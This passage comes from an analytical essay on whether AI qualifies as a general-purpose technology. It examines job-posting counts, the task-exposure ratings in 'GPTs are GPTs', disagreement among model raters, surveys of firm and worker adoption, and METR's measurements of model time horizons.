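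This points toward greater pervasiveness, but it can't replace the Gini coefficient, because when the overall share doubles, more industries pass the 1 percent mark even if the distribution is as uneven as before. Mohnen and Lee also did not separate out research postings or compare AI with rival technologies. Rerunning the original method would be difficult too, because employers have changed their vocabulary. Between 2016 and 2024, terms related to machine learning fell to 30 percent of the AI skills listed, while terms containing "AI" rose to 45 percent. A search limited to the old machine learning cluster would miss much of the growth.

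More recent figures are higher but harder to compare. Baily and colleagues report Lightcast data for May 2026 in which 7 percent of all postings mentioned AI and related skills. In the information sector the share was 31 percent, up from 10 percent in 2021. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts the US share at only 2.5 percent, after a rise of 55 percent in a year. The index's data end in 2025, but another year of growth at the same rate would bring the share only to about 3.9 percent, so either demand sped up sharply or the two counts use different definitions. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), Lightcast also updates its list of AI skills every year, so part of any increase may come from changes to the list.

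The gap between the information sector and the average suggests that demand is still very uneven, but it extends beyond specialists. Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* attributes 7 percent of AI adoption in the first quarter of 2026 to AI occupations and the rest to occupations that already existed.

Postings may also become less informative as the technology gets easier to use. Goldfarb and colleagues note that their method would miss electricity and the internet, because both spread long ago and no longer appear as distinctive skills. Language models could stop appearing in postings much sooner because, as Mohnen and Lee point out, people can use them in plain English without knowing how to program. A law firm whose staff draft letters with a chatbot every day may never mention it in a job advertisement.

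## Task exposure and actual use of large language models

Another approach is to list the tasks people do in their jobs and judge which of them a language model could speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) did this for most of the US workforce within a year of ChatGPT's release. The first "GPT" in the title is the name of OpenAI's language models, and the second is short for general-purpose technology. Three of the four authors were affiliated with OpenAI.

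### How the ratings work

The tasks come from O*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. For each task, a rater judges whether a language model would cut the time needed by at least half without lowering quality. Quality counts as unchanged if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

A task is directly exposed if a model could save that much time through an ordinary chat window. It is exposed with added software if the model could do so only with extra software built on top of it, such as a program that handles images. All other tasks are unexposed. The raters had to picture a model that could take in only about 2,000 words and knew nothing about recent events, which is rather weak by today's standards.

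There are three ways to turn these ratings into a score for an occupation. The lowest, α, counts only the directly exposed tasks. The highest, ζ, also counts every task that needs added software. The middle one, β, gives those tasks half weight, because somebody has to pay for the software first. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four are exposed with added software:

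- α = 2/10 = 0.2
- β = (2 + ½ × 4)/10 = 0.4
- ζ = (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6

The best-known results use β. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. These are 2023 estimates of what models could do, and Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast whether or when employers would use the models.

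The 19 percent figure depends heavily on the formula, falling to 3 percent with α and rising to 49 percent with ζ. The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that simple chat tools could affect over half the tasks in 1.8 percent of jobs, and that the share rises to just over 46 percent when likely software is included. β is also hard to interpret, because it gives the same score of 0.5 to an occupation in which every task needs added software and to one in which a chatbot could speed up half the tasks and do nothing for the rest.

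Eloundou and colleagues had people rate the tasks and had GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, rate them separately. The human raters were the authors and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but not the jobs, and they mostly rated general activities without seeing which occupation each belonged to. One such activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier who handles money in person and an online merchant who works entirely on a computer.

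The human and GPT-4 ratings both give a mean α of 0.14 across occupations, but they match less well on individual tasks. People and GPT-4 agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but each marked only about 15 percent of tasks that way, so they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time by chance. The correlation was 0.22. Their agreement exceeded chance by much more when the question was whether a task was exposed at all, with or without added software. They agreed on that 82 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65.

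### From exposure to the three criteria

Eloundou and colleagues conclude that language models meet all three criteria for a general-purpose technology, but their ratings bear mainly on pervasiveness. Most occupations are exposed to some degree, though very unevenly. On the human ratings, mean β is 0.06 for jobs that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, and 0.47 for jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree, such as graphic design. However, pervasiveness concerns use, and a task can be exposed for decades without anyone using a model for it. The study also rates no other technology for comparison. If raters asked the same question about spreadsheets or search engines, many office jobs would probably pass the 10 percent mark too.

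Eloundou and colleagues rely on other research, including GPT-4's better exam results than its predecessor's, as evidence that large language models are improving. That is reasonable, but the exposure scores are not part of this evidence.

The argument for innovation spawning is the weakest, because it rests on the gap between α and ζ, which is 0.32 on the human ratings. Eloundou and colleagues take this gap to indicate how much further the models could reach through software built on them. A few such products existed, including the legal research tool Casetext, but the raters only had to judge that suitable software could be developed, so the gap measures how many inventions they could imagine. The criterion also requires the sectors that use the technology to innovate. The gap is little evidence of that, since software companies might build all of these tools and hospitals and builders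 might only buy them.

### Different raters, different exposure

The choice of model used to rate tasks can affect exposure estimates as much as the choice of formula. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models and found that mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* identifies the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and reports that their estimates ranged from 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. That range is about as wide as the gap between α and ζ in the original study.

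The models' ratings also differed on which jobs are most exposed. Claude, for example, rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower. These differences can change the conclusions of later research. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment in US counties, the results ranged from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one, depending on which model had rated the jobs.

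Yin and colleagues call the method circular, because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the 80 and 19 percent figures, which come from the human ratings. Human raters aren't obviously more reliable, though, and GPT-4's scores have stayed in use. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy analysts still use the 2023 scores without accounting for newer methods. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin suggests keeping exposure scores but reporting them as ranges.

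Other evidence supports the ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, compared them with how people use Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. Tasks that the 2023 study had rated feasible, with or without added software, made up 97 percent of the observed use. They describe this as 97 percent of the observed tasks, but their chart shows shares of usage, so more common tasks count for more.

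Both findings can be true because they concern different questions. Suppose people use a model for ten out of 100 tasks. A strict rater marks 14 tasks as feasible and a generous rater marks 51, and both lists include the ten. Both raters get a perfect score on Massenkoff and McCrory's test, although the generous rater finds 3.6 times as much exposure as the strict one. A rater loses points on the test for calling a task infeasible when people already use a model for it, but not for calling too many tasks feasible.

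The 97 percent figure is still informative, because the 2023 study rated only about half of all tasks feasible, and use spread at random over the tasks would have given a figure near 50 percent. But weighting the comparison by usage tilts it toward easy cases, so it largely tests whether the raters were right about programming. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Food preparation workers account for 0.7 percent of the conversations and 8.8 percent of employment.

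Measured use, however, covers far fewer tasks than were rated feasible. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94 percent of tasks were rated feasible in 2023, but Claude covered only 33 percent. That figure leaves out other companies' models. It also understates how many tasks involve Claude at all, because Massenkoff and McCrory give half weight to tasks on which people work together with the model. Still, Claude was hardly used for some feasible tasks. Authorizing drug refills, for example, was rated as directly exposed in 2023, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. The obstacle may be the law, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. About 30 percent of workers were in occupations with no measurable coverage.

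### Counting firms or counting workers

Surveys measure use more directly, but their results vary widely. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 19 percent said yes in March 2026 and 25 percent by the start of November, according to figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead. In February 2026, half said they used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 13 percent said they used it every day, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

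*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a November 2025 survey of business executives, which implies that 78 percent of the labor force works at firms that use AI. Census Bureau researchers Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report an employment-weighted figure of 32 percent in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

| What is counted | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
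| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 19% | March 2026 | Kent Applied, from Census data |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 – January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| Workers at firms that use AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Workers who use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year | 50% | February 2026 | Kemp |
| Workers who use AI in their jobs daily | 13% | February 2026 | Kemp |

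Much of the difference comes from whether surveys count firms that use AI, workers at those firms, or workers who use it themselves. In the United States, 57 percent of firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees are only 0.9 percent of the total but employ 56 percent of workers. If all of these large firms used AI, no other firm did, and one in ten of their employees used it personally, accurate surveys would show that under 1 percent of firms used AI, 56 percent of workers were at a firm that used it, and about 6 percent of workers used it themselves.

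Allen thinks that differences in sampling and units are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. But when the Census researchers weight by employment, their result rises only from 18 to 32 percent, still far below the 78 percent from the executives' survey at about the same time, so these differences seem to explain only part of the gap. Allen also mentions that Census respondents may think the question covers only substantial use, and that senior managers may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. Only about a tenth of businesses answered the Census questions, so the firms that replied may also be unusual.

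The wording of survey questions also affects measured AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to "in any of its business functions", the share of manufacturers answering yes rose from just under 5 percent to about 12 percent. In October 2026, the bureau changed the wording again because of an executive order. The survey now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", as Willison describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), and the share of firms answering yes barely changed.

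The spread of AI use across sectors is more relevant to pervasiveness than the national total. In early May 2026, about 40 percent of firms in the information sector and 34 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with around 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). AI use in health care and social assistance has stayed slightly above the average for all firms. Use extends well beyond the technology industry, but it is uneven, and most firms still report none.

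Firms' use of AI is also often shallow. A firm counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question during the two-week period. Of the firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, found that executives use AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

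### How fast the models improve

Improvement is the criterion with the strongest evidence. Earlier studies had to infer it from the number of papers or research jobs, but researchers can now test the models directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model has a time horizon of two hours, for instance, if it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

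In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is slightly more than tripling each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that it has since doubled about every 3.6 months, or grown about tenfold per year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

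These are mostly software tasks, and improvement is harder to show when answers cannot be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found progress on tasks that are hard to score.

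A 50% success rate is also a poor guide to usefulness in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences. A pharmacist, for example, would not accept a tool that handled only half of all prescriptions correctly. The models have still improved, so quickly that the 2023 exposure ratings apply to models far weaker than the ones people use now.

### Does it need more inventions first?

Reviewers have disagreed about what this evidence shows. In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a review for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025) conclude that generative AI appears to meet all three criteria. They also make the weaker claim that it has "considerable potential to qualify". Baily and colleagues moved between the same two positions. Calvino, Haerle and Liu expect future productivity gains to come notably through innovation spawning, the criterion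 with the least direct evidence.

Bresnahan, who helped write the original definition of a general-purpose technology, is more skeptical. *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (Bresnahan, 2024) argues that the early commercial uses of AI were extremely profitable but narrow. Companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google already ran on software and collected data automatically, so they could use better predictions without rebuilding their operations. A builder or a hospital would have to change much more. Bresnahan expects a growth boom if uses as valuable as the early ones spread across the economy, but he thinks this will take further inventions, and some of the paths toward them have stalled.

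The 2023 exposure ratings partly support him. About 70 percent of the tasks that human raters considered exposed needed additional software, so most of the potential depended on products that somebody still had to build.

There is now much more evidence on how widely AI has spread than on whether firms have made the inventions he had in mind. The chat window was itself an important invention. Programmers could already use earlier versions of the model behind ChatGPT, but use grew rapidly only after OpenAI gave it a simple interface. This ease of use helps explain why health care has kept pace with the rest of the economy in adopting AI.

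But most of this use seems to require little change in how a firm works. Bonney and colleagues report that among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85 percent use it for writing or editing. AI is most common in sales and marketing, strategy and IT. It is least common in distribution, production and sourcing, where a firm would usually have to connect it to machines, stock or suppliers. Two-thirds of the firms that use AI say it only helps people with their existing tasks.

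The effects so far are also small. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is less than half a percent a year. They may overlook small gains, and their forecasts could be too low if the models keep improving at the current rate.

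In the Census data, firms that use AI in more functions and invest more in changing their operations around it tend to perform better commercially. This fits the idea that complementary changes improve performance, but it could also mean only that successful firms have more money to spend on such changes.
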